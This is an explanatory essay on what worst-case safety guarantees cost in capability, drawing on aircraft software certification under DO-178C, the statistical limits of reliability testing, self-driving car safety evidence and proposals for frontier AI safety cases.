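# What worst-case safety guarantees cost in capability: avionics, medical devices, self-driving cars and frontier AI

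## What a worst-case guarantee is and how to count its cost

A worst-case guarantee is a claim that a system will stay within a stated limit of harm under every condition in a stated set, including rare and hostile ones. Good average performance is not enough to meet it. A flight computer that works on 999 flights in 1,000 still fails too often for any airline to use. For decades, aviation authorities have asked for something close to worst-case guarantees, and makers of medical devices and self-driving cars face related demands. Some researchers and developers now want similar evidence for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

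Engineers call the work of producing such evidence assurance. It consists of the tests, analyses and arguments that justify confidence in a system's safety. It often ends in certification, an authority's formal decision that a product meets its safety requirements. The demand's cost in capability is the useful function that developers exclude, delay, restrict or make more expensive to meet it. Such demands may stall deployment, so that people go without a better product. They may also shift deployment, as users who cannot get or afford the assured system turn to a less-assured one. Or they may improve the engineering, in which case part of the apparent cost brings a benefit. A single rule may well have all of these effects on different firms.

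### Five kinds of guarantee

People use "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. The strongest is a mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a proof about an AI system would need: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification for all inputs. The proof holds only relative to the world model. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a system with a proof of safety over n steps is safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, that lower bound is about 37%, and improving the proof would not raise it.

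*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise says that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee if its assumptions hold. It adds that the methods available at the time could not support strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) found that quantitative bounds were still neither common nor practical for frontier AI.

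A numerical bound on failure is weaker than a proof of perfect behaviour, because it allows the system to fail but limits how often. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures, for example, is about one in a billion per flight hour. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample limit for frontier AI, under which a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is unacceptable. Showing that a system meets such a bound is harder than stating it.

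A developer who conforms to a demanding process shows that the right reviews, tests and documents exist, but makes no direct claim about failure. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, requires this kind of evidence. *DesCert* (2022), a study of how to make certification cheaper and more rigorous, points out that such prescribed activities affect safety only indirectly.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Buhl and colleagues divide it into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the safety case applies. The reviewer initially presumes that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

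The weakest kind is "no worse than a human". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparison with human or system baselines among the types of argument in use. Self-driving cars are usually measured against the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Comparing averages puts no limit on the worst case, because a car could crash less often than people do and still fail where almost any person would cope. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo, the leading US robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed.

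This ranking is rough, since a safety case may contain a proof, a bound or only a comparison. Tests also vary in strength. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through ad-hoc and standardised tests, up to level 10, a proof short enough for humans to read and check. They consider only levels 8 to 10 to give strong guarantees.

### How weaker evidence stands in for stronger

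Certifiers mostly ask for the strong kinds of guarantee and accept the weaker kinds as evidence. Aircraft software is the clearest example. The computer scientist John Rushby explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) that the regulations set tolerable failure rates for the aircraft's functions, while the software guidelines address only whether the code meets its requirements, which is called correctness. The guidelines call for more evidence of correctness where a failure would be worse. Why should more evidence of correctness imply a lower rate of failure?

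Rushby's answer, which builds on earlier work by other researchers, is to treat the evidence as bearing on the chance that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software contributes nothing to the failure probability, so

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

Different industries try to limit different factors. Nuclear regulators assume the software is imperfect, setting P(imperfect) to 1, and ask for enough random testing to show that the chance of imperfect software failing is below a threshold, typically one in a thousand. Aircraft certification assumes imperfect software will fail, setting that chance to 1, and relies entirely on a low P(imperfect). To reach one in a billion this way, the guidelines would have to leave only about a one-in-a-billion chance of any safety flaw. Rushby doubts that they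 do. Based on known incidents, and allowing for the heavy testing that aircraft undergo anyway, he thinks the most demanding level may deliver only about one in ten thousand. He also thinks that the system works rather well, but that nobody knows exactly how well or why.

A substitute for a worst-case guarantee may therefore be good without being such a guarantee. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) goes further and says that no method of assurance gives an absolute guarantee, because engineers must search a potentially infinite space of circumstances with finite resources. In practice, a regulator who demands a worst-case guarantee is choosing which substitute to accept, and that choice largely determines how much capability is lost.

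### Certification by standard and by safety case

In certification by standard, an industry body or regulator decides in advance what evidence a developer must produce, whereas in certification by safety case the developer chooses the methods and must argue that they are sufficient.

Standards draw on a great deal of accumulated experience, and according to Rushby, a system built to them is very likely to be adequately safe. But they change slowly and can obstruct new designs and new ways of checking designs. A general standard may also fit a particular system badly, with requirements that are too strict in some places and too weak in others. Because the standard does not state its own safety argument, a weak requirement can go unnoticed and the product can still be certified.

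Even developers who want to improve on a standard can go wrong when it doesn't state its reasons. One objective for the most critical aircraft software is that tests derived from the requirements exercise the branches of the code. Its evident purpose is thorough testing, but it also forces engineers to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement calls for. A developer who proposes a modern alternative could test just as thoroughly and lose the other two benefits without knowing it. NASA's Langley Research Center has since reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C in a report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

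A safety case can be tailored to one system. It could give stronger assurance at lower cost, since it omits work that the system does not need, and it leaves more room for innovation. But it may not be credible. After a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless. Rushby thinks the main danger is that so few people review a safety case. A community debates a standard, but perhaps only the developer and one regulator read a case written for one system, and people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. He proposes a hybrid in which the community agrees on templates and developers adapt them.

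Rules and safety cases also have different costs. Buhl and colleagues observe that developers can often show compliance with rules more cheaply and with more legal certainty, unless the rules demand useless work. Safety cases cost regulators more to review because each needs fresh judgement, though they may cost less to set up. Buhl and colleagues also concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that a proper safety case starts with development, while it can still change the design, and continues until decommissioning. It criticises much of the work on frontier AI for building the argument around the moment of deployment.

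Which approach is better depends on the product. Passenger aircraft resemble one another and change in generations 10 or 20 years apart, so a common standard suits them. Rushby doubts that it would suit medical devices, which vary far more. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) strongly recommends a safety case for new infusion pumps, according to *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019).

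### Who decides, and when

The same evidence costs more or less capability depending on who must accept it and whether the product can reach users in the meantime.

| Field | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The aviation authority, for a complete aircraft or engine | Before entry into service |
| Medical devices (US) | The FDA, with more review for higher risk classes | Before sale for riskier devices; most of the lowest-risk ones need no prior review |
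| Cars (US) | The manufacturer, which certifies its own vehicles | Before sale; the regulator can test and seek recalls later |
| Frontier AI | The developer, under its own safety framework, with new state laws on disclosure and audit | Before release by the developer's own rules; outside checks vary by law |

Cars are regulated very differently from aircraft. US law requires the manufacturer to certify that each vehicle meets federal standards. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, does not certify vehicles, but it runs its own compliance tests. The standards were developed with human drivers in mind. In July 2026, the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, finally described plans for federal requirements on how self-driving cars must behave. Claims Journal reports that officials hope to finish them before President Trump's term ends. Morrison wants objective tests, so that a manufacturer can know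 for certain whether a vehicle passes.

Frontier AI developers have mostly decided for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, found that governments commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, whereas AI relied mainly on self-governance. Developers' own safety frameworks could offer little evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's framework 10% on evidence that its assurance processes would be good enough, because the framework did not define what those processes had to achieve.

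### How capability is lost

If an authority accepts only certain evidence, it rules out any design whose developers can't produce that evidence, however well the design performs. Such a requirement can also rule out methods of checking. The predecessor of DO-178C used the word "test" for verification so often that developers who had mathematically verified their code struggled to get credit for it.

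More often, the developer can keep the design but has to do more work. *DesCert* calls certification the most expensive part of developing safety-critical software, in both time and money. The share of that expense due to the safety requirement depends on what the firm would have done anyway. Buhl and colleagues distinguish the cost of managing risk, which falls only on developers who do not already manage it well, from the cost of documenting it, which falls on all developers.

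Safety cases cause delay when regulators must approve them before licensing a facility or operator, as in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail in some countries. An approved product may also be hard to change. Modifying a component can require engineers to trace the effects through the safety case's whole argument and sometimes re-evaluate it, as *ACCESS* (2024) describes, so some improvements never seem worth the effort. A sketch of a frontier AI safety case by Buhl and colleagues tries to reduce this problem by including a margin for some further training and a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software. Beyond that margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

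Finally, the developer may get approval for less than the system can do. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying that the probability of failure stays below a chosen limit, but only for inputs within a defined range. The system then needs a detector to recognise inputs outside that range at run time. Narrowing the range makes the proof easier but the product less useful.

### The accounting

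These losses matter only against what the assurance buys. The sum to work out for any demand is

net effect = harm averted by the extra assurance − benefit lost while waiting − added harm from diversion.

Diversion happens when users or developers move to a less-assured system because the assured one is late, expensive or limited. Each of the three answers assumes that a different term dominates: averted harm if demands for guarantees mostly improve engineering, lost benefit if they stall deployment, and diversion if they shift deployment to less-assured systems. In the formula, an excluded design counts as a permanent delay.

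Take a toy case. An existing technology causes 100 harms a year, and a new system, ready today, would cut that to 50. Two more years of assurance would cut it to 40. Waiting forgoes 50 averted harms in each of two years, so it costs 100. After that the better-assured system saves 10 a year compared with the early version, and the wait breaks even after ten years of use. In general, with a delay of D years and yearly harms of h₀ from the old technology, h₁ from the early system and h₂ from the later one, the break-even time is

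T = D × (h₀ − h₁) / (h₁ − h₂).

The answer depends on things that the toy case holds fixed. If a successor replaces the system after five years of use, waiting has added 100 harms and prevented 50. If the delay drives some users to a product that adds 10 harms a year, the break-even point moves from ten years to twelve. If the developer can instead release early and bring the system down to 40 harms a year after four years in service, waiting prevents 10 harms a year for only two years, a total of 20 against the 100 it added. This last result holds only if the regulator lets the developer update a product already in use.

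Gains and losses are also easier to compare for self-driving cars than for frontier AI. With cars, both can be counted in injuries, since making a car safer prevents some and releasing it late fails to prevent others. Much of the benefit of frontier AI is work done or knowledge gained, and weighing that against deaths requires a value judgement that the formula can't provide.

Rare disasters change the calculation most. Suppose the early system also has a 1% chance each year of an accident that causes 2,000 harms, and the two years of assurance remove that risk. The accident adds 20 expected harms a year, bringing the early system's total to 70. Waiting then causes 60 extra harms in total but prevents 30 a year afterwards, so it breaks even after two years of use instead of ten. But a trial of the early system lasting a few years would most likely include no such accident, so it would show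 only 50 harms a year.

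## Why testing cannot show that a failure is rare enough

A short trial will probably miss a rare disaster. For the failures that worry aviation authorities most, no feasible trial is long enough to show that they are rare enough. Certifiers therefore also have to rely on other evidence, and it is less clear what that evidence proves about failure rates.

### Where one in a billion comes from

US aviation rules require a catastrophic failure, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, to be "extremely improbable". Official guidance explains the phrase as so unlikely that nobody expects the failure during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby shows how to turn this into a number. Suppose that 100 aircraft of a type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in all. Each aircraft has 10 critical systems, and each system can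 fail catastrophically in 10 ways, which makes 100 failure conditions. The budget for each condition is then about

1 / (10,000,000 hours × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour,

or one in a billion flight hours. This is the very edge of the requirement, since 100 conditions at exactly that rate would still produce one expected catastrophe over the life of the fleet.

European guidance derives the same figure from accident history. The generation of aircraft before the heavy use of software had about one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures caused about a tenth of those, or about one per ten million hours. Dividing that rate by the same 100 failure conditions gives one per billion hours for each condition.

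Both derivations are rough, and the first assumes smaller fleets than some of today's, since manufacturers now build some types in the thousands. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that if 1,000 aircraft carry a system that just meets the target, there is about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in 30 years. So the target isn't absurdly strict, given how many hours aircraft fly.

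### How long the test would have to be

Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). After T clean hours, an engineer can reject, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives the upper bound:

λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T.

A thousand hours without a failure therefore support a claim of at most three failures per thousand hours. Supporting a claim of at most one failure per billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, which is over 340,000 years on one unit, or over 340 years on a thousand units running at once.

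In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a slightly stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A unit that just met this target would run for over a million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 units at once would cut the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten units.

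They also examined shortcuts, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take hundreds of thousands of years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones cause failures less often. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

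Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If each of three versions independently fails on one input in a million, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But some inputs are hard for every team, which makes joint failures more likely. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Engineers could measure the rate of joint failure directly, but for flight software that would take as long as the original test.

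Computers are much faster than they were in 1993, so engineers can simulate far more operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcome this but point out that the doubt then moves to the test equipment and to whatever judges whether the program's answers are right. Testing can still settle more modest claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

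### The same sum for cars

Road deaths are common enough to make the required testing less impractical. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to support various claims about their safety. The times below assume 100 cars driving at 25 miles per hour day and night.

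| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

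The 275 million miles comes from applying the 3/T rule to the human death rate. The larger figures are more realistic because they allow for some deaths during the test. They also grow quickly as the difference in safety between self-driving cars and human drivers shrinks. If the cars were only 5% safer, testing the last claim about deaths would take 215 billion miles. The human death rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

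A bigger fleet can collect the evidence faster. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimates that 10,000 cars would take six weeks to drive the 275 million miles. Waymo already has thousands of cars on the road, so it can collect some of this evidence in ordinary service. But a company with 10,000 cars in service has already released its product, so a regulator who wanted the evidence before release would not have it.

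A regulator who required proof by testing that failures are rare enough would keep out self-driving cars and fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Littlewood and Strigini note that those computers add functions that older controls lacked, such as some protection against pilot error. Passengers would lose that protection because nobody could prove that the software was safe enough, even if it was. British nuclear guidelines instead limited the reliability that could be claimed for safety-critical software to one failure in 10,000 demands, which led to a return to separate, redundant safety mechanisms.

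### From correctness to a failure rate

Even a superb service record proves surprisingly little by itself. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. For that observer,

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours there is an even chance of another 1,000.

*Design for Validation* reports that when the Airbus A320 was new, an official at Britain's aviation authority admitted that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software. The A320 family went on to fly about 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure, according to Rushby's *Explaining Software Certification*. On that record alone, the chance of another 100 million hours without such a failure is about 50%, and the chance of another billion is about 9%. Hardly any passengers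 think the odds are that bad, so their confidence must rest on something besides the flight record.

Some of the confidence that a failure is rare enough presumably comes from the assurance work, but it is unclear how evidence that software is correct can support a claim about its failure rate. From DO-178C's level B to level A, the tolerable failure rate drops a hundredfold, while the number of objectives rises only from 69 to 71.

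Bertolino and Strigini's *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (1998) describes two extreme positions in the debate. In the "statistical" view, only realistic testing or operation can support a claim about reliability. The "perfectionist" view requires convincing signs that the software has no faults. Rushby worked with Littlewood, Strigini and others to develop an answer that uses both kinds of evidence.

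It starts, as before, from the chance that the software is perfect. Let p be the chance that it is not, and q the chance that imperfect software fails on any one flight. Then

P(no failure in n flights) = (1 − p) + p × (1 − q)ⁿ.

As the number of flights grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same. If assurance reduces p to 1%, there is at least a 99% chance that the fleet never has a catastrophic software failure, however long it flies. This holds for any value of q, so nobody has to show that q is as low as one in a billion.

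That leaves the other 1%, in which the software might fail on almost every flight. Rushby replies that only a few aircraft of a new type fly at first. Ten aircraft make perhaps 10,000 flights in their first six months, so flight testing only has to show that even imperfect software would probably complete those flights without failing. Each period without a failure then supports confidence in the next, larger one. Rushby suggests that a q of one in 1,000 would be low enough at the start, but this looks too high. At that rate, imperfect software would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000 flights without failing, compared with about 90% if q were one in 100,000.

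How much does the prior confidence contribute? Suppose that a fleet has flown T hours without a failure, and let x be the chance that imperfect software would have lasted that long. If the conditions of use stay the same, the chance of a failure in the next T hours is at most

p × x × (1 − x) / (1 − p).

Since x(1 − x) is never more than a quarter, a p of 1% keeps this chance to about 0.25% at most, whatever the imperfect software's failure rate. An observer with no prior opinion would put it at 50%. For a future ten times as long as the record, the figures are about 0.7% and 91%. Most of the difference comes from the prior, which limits the risk to 1% before the first flight. The flight record then cuts that limit to 0.25%.

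### Where the 99% would come from

The argument therefore needs a good reason to believe in a p of 1%. Rushby calls that value "not unreasonable", but he doesn't give evidence for it by saying so. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) combine claims of correctness with predictions of reliability, but they also say that engineers have no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions will keep the failure rate below a given threshold.

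A development process's track record could justify the prior. Suppose a project counts as a success if its software never fails dangerously in its whole life. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer with no initial opinion, n successes in n projects give the next project a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. Ten successes give 92%. Reaching 99% takes 98 successes without a failure, on projects similar enough to be counted together. No one has published such a record. Rushby notes that aircraft companies keep their internal data private, and Littlewood and Strigini found in 2011 that there was still little hard evidence that recommended practices work.

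One substitute is to ask experts. In *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini propose asking them to imagine systems that had met one group of DO-178C objectives and estimate how many would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives address. They would then combine the estimates for each group into one figure for the whole standard. Rushby (2014) proposes testing the theory by experiment.

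Evidence that software is correct shows only that it meets its requirements, and the requirements themselves can be mistaken. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because fuel was not reaching them, and it landed in Amsterdam. Both of its fuel-control computers had faults. The system gave control to the computer it rated healthier, but that computer couldn't send commands. The system also held back the backups because the two computers had not both failed completely. Rushby uses this as an example of correct but imperfect software, and reports that essentially all flight software failures come from flawed requirements. Checking the code more thoroughly against those requirements would not have helped much.

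Software size also affects the probability of perfection. According to Rushby, flight software has doubled in size about every two years. If dangerous faults occur independently and at a fixed density, each doubling squares the probability of perfection. A 99% probability would fall to about 72% after ten years of this growth, unless assurance also improved.

Ladkin (2005) would abandon claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. That seems too strong a response to the perfection argument, which is still useful with a weaker prior. Someone who starts out 90% confident that the software is perfect, instead of 99%, can still, after T hours without a failure, put the risk of one in the next T hours at under 3%. But the argument can't yet show that level A software meets the one-in-a-billion target. Rushby acknowledges that it explains confidence over the life of a fleet but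 does not establish the hourly rate.

### When the future stops resembling the past

All these calculations assume that future use will resemble past use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of actual use, and that engineers have no method for using a reliability figure from one environment to predict reliability in another. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

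An intelligent attacker breaks the assumption. Rushby explains that a bug causes a failure whenever the right circumstances occur, so the failure has a probability only because those circumstances arise by chance. An attacker can choose them. If one input in a trillion makes a system fail, random testing will almost certainly miss it, and ordinary users may never encounter it. But an attacker who finds that input can send it every time, to every copy of the system at once. The 3/T bound doesn't cover this case, because it is based on how often bad inputs arose by chance. A claim of perfection could still hold under attack, but only if the engineers had included hostile inputs among the conditions the software must handle.

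Changes to the system also break the assumption, because a failure-free record applies only to the version that was running. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make software worse by an unlimited amount, and the only way they see to gain high confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without a failure. That is tolerable for aircraft, which change slowly, but much harder for frontier AI models, which developers replace within months and some users deliberately try to subvert. Even a fleet of 10,000 self-driving cars that received new software every six weeks would complete its 275 million miles on each version just as the developer replaced it.

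## Avionics software: what certification demands and what it costs

If a flight record can't show that failures are rare enough, much of the confidence has to come from engineering work done before the first flight. DO-178C sets out that work for airliner software. RTCA, a US organisation in which manufacturers, airlines, academics and regulators agree on guidelines, issued the first version in 1982. It completely rewrote the guidelines as DO-178B in 1992 and finished DO-178C about two decades later. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) explains that the committee was told to keep DO-178C compatible with DO-178B where it could, so the newer version is an update rather than a new approach. Most of the published evidence concerns DO-178B, but it should largely apply to DO-178C too.

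### One function, from hazard to approval

Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. Engineers start with this function rather than its software and ask what would happen if it failed, worked wrongly or operated when it shouldn't. According to Rushby, the last two are often worse than the first. If the reversers fail after touchdown, the landing run is longer, but the wheel brakes still work. A reverser that deploys in flight could make the aircraft uncontrollable.

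The engineers then put each failure into one of five categories, from catastrophic to no effect. Deployment in flight is catastrophic, so it falls under the one-in-a-billion target, and a single failure must not be able to cause it. The designers might therefore add a second lock, which they would also have to analyse because a new safety device can introduce new hazards.

Eventually the designers reach a component whose internals they don't analyse for safety, such as the program that commands the reversers. They write requirements for it and from then on check only whether the code meets them. The program's software level depends on the worst failure it could contribute to, which here means level A. A different design can sometimes lower the level and reduce the work, for example by adding an independent lock that stops the program from releasing a reverser on its own.

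| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | DO-178C objectives that need independence | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 57 | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 28 | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
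| E | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

In DO-178C, 43 of the 71 objectives cover verification, such as reviewing the requirements, tracing each one to the code and testing the finished program. Moving from level B to level A mostly changes who does this checking. The number of objectives that require independence rises from 18 to 30, and for a verification objective, independence means that someone other than the author checks the work. Part of the extra cost of level A is therefore paying a second engineer to look at the same work.

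EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance on aircraft software from the European aviation regulator, describes the standard as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. A developer who chooses an alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and get the regulator's approval. Few developers can be sure in advance what will count as equivalent, which makes this option less useful.

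In the US, much of the work of checking that developers have met the requirements falls to engineers whom the FAA approves but the companies employ. They review the project at several stages. Rushby acknowledges the apparent conflict of interest, but he also points out that insiders may know a system better than outsiders could, and that the arrangement lets the FAA put more people on the job. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes DO-178B as so imprecise that one evaluator might accept a completed checklist where another, drawing on experience, would list numerous deficiencies. Extra guidance and training made the results more consistent but the process more prescriptive.

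The FAA certifies only complete aircraft or engines, never the reverser program by itself, because many hazards arise from unexpected interactions between systems. In 2009, for example, a Boeing 747 was taking off from Johannesburg when false signals indicated that thrust reversers had unlatched. The signals made panels on the front edge of the wings retract, although the aircraft needed them for lift at low speed. Tests of the reverser software alone could hardly have revealed this hazard. But under this policy, a supplier can formally reuse evidence from one aircraft on the next only for certain kinds of software, such as operating systems.

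### The coverage criterion

The best-known requirement at level A is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision is a point where the program can take one of two branches, and a condition is one of the true-or-false values that determine which branch it takes. MC/DC requires tests showing that changing each condition alone can change the outcome of the decision.

Suppose that the reversers may deploy only if

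pilot selects reverse AND (weight on wheels OR wheels spinning).

Four tests are enough:

| Test | Pilot selects reverse | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Reversers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pilot's selection, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight on the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in whether the wheels are spinning. The outcome changes within each pair, so each condition affects it independently. Trying every combination would take eight tests. The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough for MC/DC.

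Level B requires only that tests produce both outcomes of each decision, which takes two tests. An engineer could set all three conditions to "yes" in one test and change only the pilot's selection to "no" in the other. Both tests would pass even if the programmer had typed AND in place of OR inside the brackets. Test 1 in the table would expose the mistake, because the faulty program would keep the reversers locked.

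According to Rushby, the criterion's two less obvious purposes are to ensure that the requirements are detailed and that there is no stray code. It serves both only if engineers derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. Suppose the requirements say only that the reversers must stay locked in flight. An engineer tests one case on the ground and one in the air, then finds that the "wheels spinning" condition never decided the outcome. Nothing in the requirements justifies a test for that condition, so the team has to specify what counts as being on the ground, in almost as much detail as the code.

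The same measurement also reveals stray code. If a programmer leaves in a branch that unlocks the reversers for maintenance, and no requirement mentions it, no test based on the requirements will run it, so the measurement will show a gap. Rushby explains that such code can be dangerous because a branch that looks unreachable can sometimes be reached, and the program then does something nobody intended.

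In a survey of practitioners cited by the National Research Council, 59% said that MC/DC testing rarely revealed errors and 12% said that it never did. Three-quarters called its cost and time substantial or nearly prohibitive. But finding errors is only the most visible purpose of MC/DC. A team might also benefit by writing better requirements because it expects its test coverage to be measured, and the tests might then find few errors.

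*Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, doubts whether the benefits of MC/DC justify the cost. It also warns that developers can, deliberately or not, structure code in ways that make the criterion easier to meet. In the reverser example, a programmer could work out "weight or spinning" on one line and combine the result with the pilot's selection on another. The criterion would then apply to two smaller decisions, and the tests for them might miss mistakes in how they combine. The study still recommends keeping MC/DC until someone develops a better method.

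### What the work costs

Public figures on cost are scarce. Philip Koopman, who researches software safety at Carnegie Mellon University, quotes a study by Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic management organisation. It gives a productivity of 3 to 12 lines of code a day at level A and 15 to 40 at level C. At the midpoints, a program of 50,000 lines takes

50,000 / 7.5 ≈ 6,700 person-days at level A,

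50,000 / 27.5 ≈ 1,800 person-days at level C.

With 220 working days in a year, that is about 30 person-years at level A and eight at level C. The result depends heavily on the assumed rates. Across their full ranges, the same program could take about 4,200 to 16,700 person-days at level A and 1,250 to 3,300 at level C.

Even measured rates would not isolate the cost of the stricter level. Level A programs tend to do harder jobs, such as controlling the flight surfaces, and would take longer to write under any rules. But level C software must itself meet 62 objectives, so comparing the two levels leaves out whatever those objectives add to the cost of ordinary software.

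The extra work per aircraft also depends on the size of the fleet. The example's extra 4,900 person-days come to about five per aircraft in a fleet of 1,000, but nearly 100 per aircraft in a fleet of 50. A large manufacturer can absorb the cost of a new level A function much more easily than a firm that makes a few specialised aircraft, so the smaller firm is more likely to leave the function out.

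Most of the figures that firms do publish come from vendors of certification tools, training and consultancy, who have a commercial reason to make the work look expensive without their help and affordable with it. Heimdahl and colleagues, in a study for the FAA, concluded that avionics software was relatively free from errors but quite expensive. They too had ties to the market, since three of them worked for Safeware Engineering, a safety engineering company. In a poll they ran, nearly half of the respondents thought that software assurance raised costs and 57% thought that it reduced errors. The poll is weak evidence about the industry because only 64 of the 490 requests produced usable responses.

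Some of the cost comes from how developers produce the evidence. The National Research Council observed that teams building highly dependable software mostly use ordinary commercial methods and add far more reviews, documents and tests. Changing the methods can save money without lowering the standard. Heimdahl and colleagues report that Airbus and the French aircraft maker Dassault replaced some testing with formal verification, or mathematical proof. The biggest savings came in maintenance, because engineers could rerun a proof after a change instead of rewriting and repeating tests. Engineers at Rockwell Collins, an avionics supplier, modeled the requirements mathematically and found mistakes in them before anyone had written the code.

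Heimdahl and colleagues caution that an engineer who checks a program by hand may notice a mistake that the check was not meant to find, while a tool probably won't. Nobody has measured how much safety comes from these chance discoveries, so a firm that automates the work could lose some of that safety without realising.

### Whether it works

The safety record is the best argument for the certification process. Rushby wrote in 2011 that investigators had blamed no crash in passenger service on software error. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) found the same for accidents that destroyed an aircraft, with over 22,000 certified jets in service.

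Both statements depend on what counts as a software error. In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw, and its computers took several seconds to detect that it was on the ground and blocked the thrust reversers until then. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Daniels cites the accident as a case in which software correctly implemented requirements that were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. The software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, also acted as its requirements specified. The record still supports the claim that certified code rarely departs from its requirements, but not the broader claim that certified software never contributes to a fatal crash.

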